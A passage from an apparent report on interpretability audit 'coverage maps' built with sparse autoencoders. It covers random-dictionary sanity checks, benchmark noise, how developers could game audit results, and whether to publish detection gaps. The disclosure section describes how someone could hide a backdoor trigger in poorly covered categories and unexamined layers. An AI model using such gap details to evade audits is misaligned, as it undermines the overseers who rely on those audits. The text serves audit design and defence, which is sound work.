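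A coverage map can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid, and should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For a coverage map, the obvious conditions are that the model's weights, the dictionary and the method for labelling latents haven't changed. Further training could move content to another layer, so even a small update to the model is a good reason to retest at least some cells.

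### Do random dictionaries score just as well?

Two papers from 2026 give good reasons to doubt some of the measures a coverage map relies on. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dictionaries that score well have found a model's real features.

The first test used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of these directions. Some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. The four types of SAE trained on these vectors explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones.

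They then compared fully trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with SAEs that were partly random. In one kind, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from those values. In a third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. The paper's headline comparisons are close:

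| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels at predicting activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the best single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling these SAEs "random" somewhat understates how much they had learned. Where directions could move, training could turn them by up to 37 degrees, which is a substantial change. SAEs with fixed directions explained only 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, but at one setting they still matched the trained SAEs on the single-latent probe, with a score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

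Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Auditors can run the same tests on a partly random dictionary and report its scores in the same cell as the trained dictionary's. In the worked example, if the best five latents of the partly random dictionary read the last digit 25% of the time, the trained dictionary's 30% would be weak evidence that it had learned to isolate digits. This control takes little compute for a small model, since each dictionary in the study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

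This objection applies less to the lost share than to the isolated share. The lost share is measured by comparing probes on the original activations with probes on the reconstruction, which shows what survives whether or not any individual latent is meaningful.

### How noisy are the scores?

Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

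For a probe on the best five latents, using the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, a difference of 0.008 was enough to make a comparison meaningful. The threshold was 0.016 for label scores, 0.035 for an older single-latent probe test with only five datasets, and 0.083 for one setting of the Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) test. The average TPP score was only 0.094, so most comparisons at that setting would be meaningless.

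TPP and a related test, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), switch off latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes. Both had worse problems than noise. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the dictionaries worse. On artificial data, the standard version of SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test, and a coverage map doesn't need them.

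Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, with three random seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Auditors therefore shouldn't choose between similar dictionaries because of a small difference in one score. But noise of about 0.01 can't explain a drop from 95% to 60%, so these metrics should still detect large gaps. If auditors repeated each measurement with several seeds and reported the spread, readers could judge whether a difference exceeds the noise.

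### Gaming the map

A developer who wants a good map could choose easy rows or test texts that resemble the dictionary's training data. A less obvious trick is to use a bad probe on the original activations. If that probe scored 65% in the worked example instead of 95%, the lost share would fall from 41% to

(65 − 60) / (65 − 10) = 5/55, or about 9%

The dictionary would look much better even though it had not changed. A reader can detect this only if the report includes all the raw accuracies and describes how hard the auditors tried to find a good probe.

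Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. For a coverage map, the outside auditor should at least choose some of the rows and keep some test texts private. SecureBio, which assesses AI models, already keeps some of its evaluation tasks secret and regularly checks whether models do better on the tasks that aren't secret.

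Developers should also avoid training the model to improve its audit results, because training could make the known content easier to detect without making the rest any easier to detect.

### What if the list of content is incomplete?

Nobody has a complete list of what language models represent, so a map could have good ratings in every named row and still omit the content that matters. The row for unattributed error partly addresses this, because that error increases when the dictionary loses content the auditors haven't thought of.

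However, the row won't reflect unknown content that the dictionary splits, because split content adds nothing to the error. Auditors can roughly estimate how much there might be by reporting the share of latents active on a typical token that have no useful label. Even this is incomplete, since a latent with a sensible label can still carry part of something else. For example, the labels on the temperature latents don't reveal the scale those latents belong to.

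When someone discovers a behaviour that an audit missed, the auditors can add the content that behaviour depended on to the list as a new row and recheck older maps. Until then, a map with good ratings supports only the claim that the audit could have detected the listed kinds of content.

### Who should see the gaps?

Publishing what an audit can't detect could help someone evade it. A person tampering with a model could choose a trigger from the category the audit covers worst and target the layers that nobody examined. The published details could also end up in the training text of later models.

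How much a report helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. Anyone can already read that dictionaries split numbers and have trouble with bindings, so a public statement that an audit had low sensitivity to numbers gives an attacker little new information. A particular model's exact detection limits, planted signals and list of unexamined layers would be much more useful to an attacker.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't correct a mistake in a map they haven't seen, or build tools for a gap they don't know about. Customers and the public may read "the audit found nothing" as stronger evidence than it is.

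Existing proposals and rules mostly solve this with two versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. Under the European Commission's code, the AI Office gets the developer's report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Where a public summary is necessary, the developer can remove details that would undermine its safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

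A coverage map is easy to divide this way. The public version could list every row, with its worst rating and the kind of check that covers the gap. The restricted version would add the layers, measurements, detection limits and planted signals. "Not examined" should always be public, because omitting it would mislead readers about what the audit covered. Some details could become public once the developer has closed a gap or withdrawn the model.

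The main danger of restricted disclosure is that a developer can call a result sensitive when it is only embarrassing. The EU code limits this for independent evaluators of models already on the market, since the developer normally can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days. SecureBio doesn't let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and it says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. The same rule would work for a coverage map. If a detection limit were redacted, an independent evaluator would still tell readers whether it changes what they should believe about the model.
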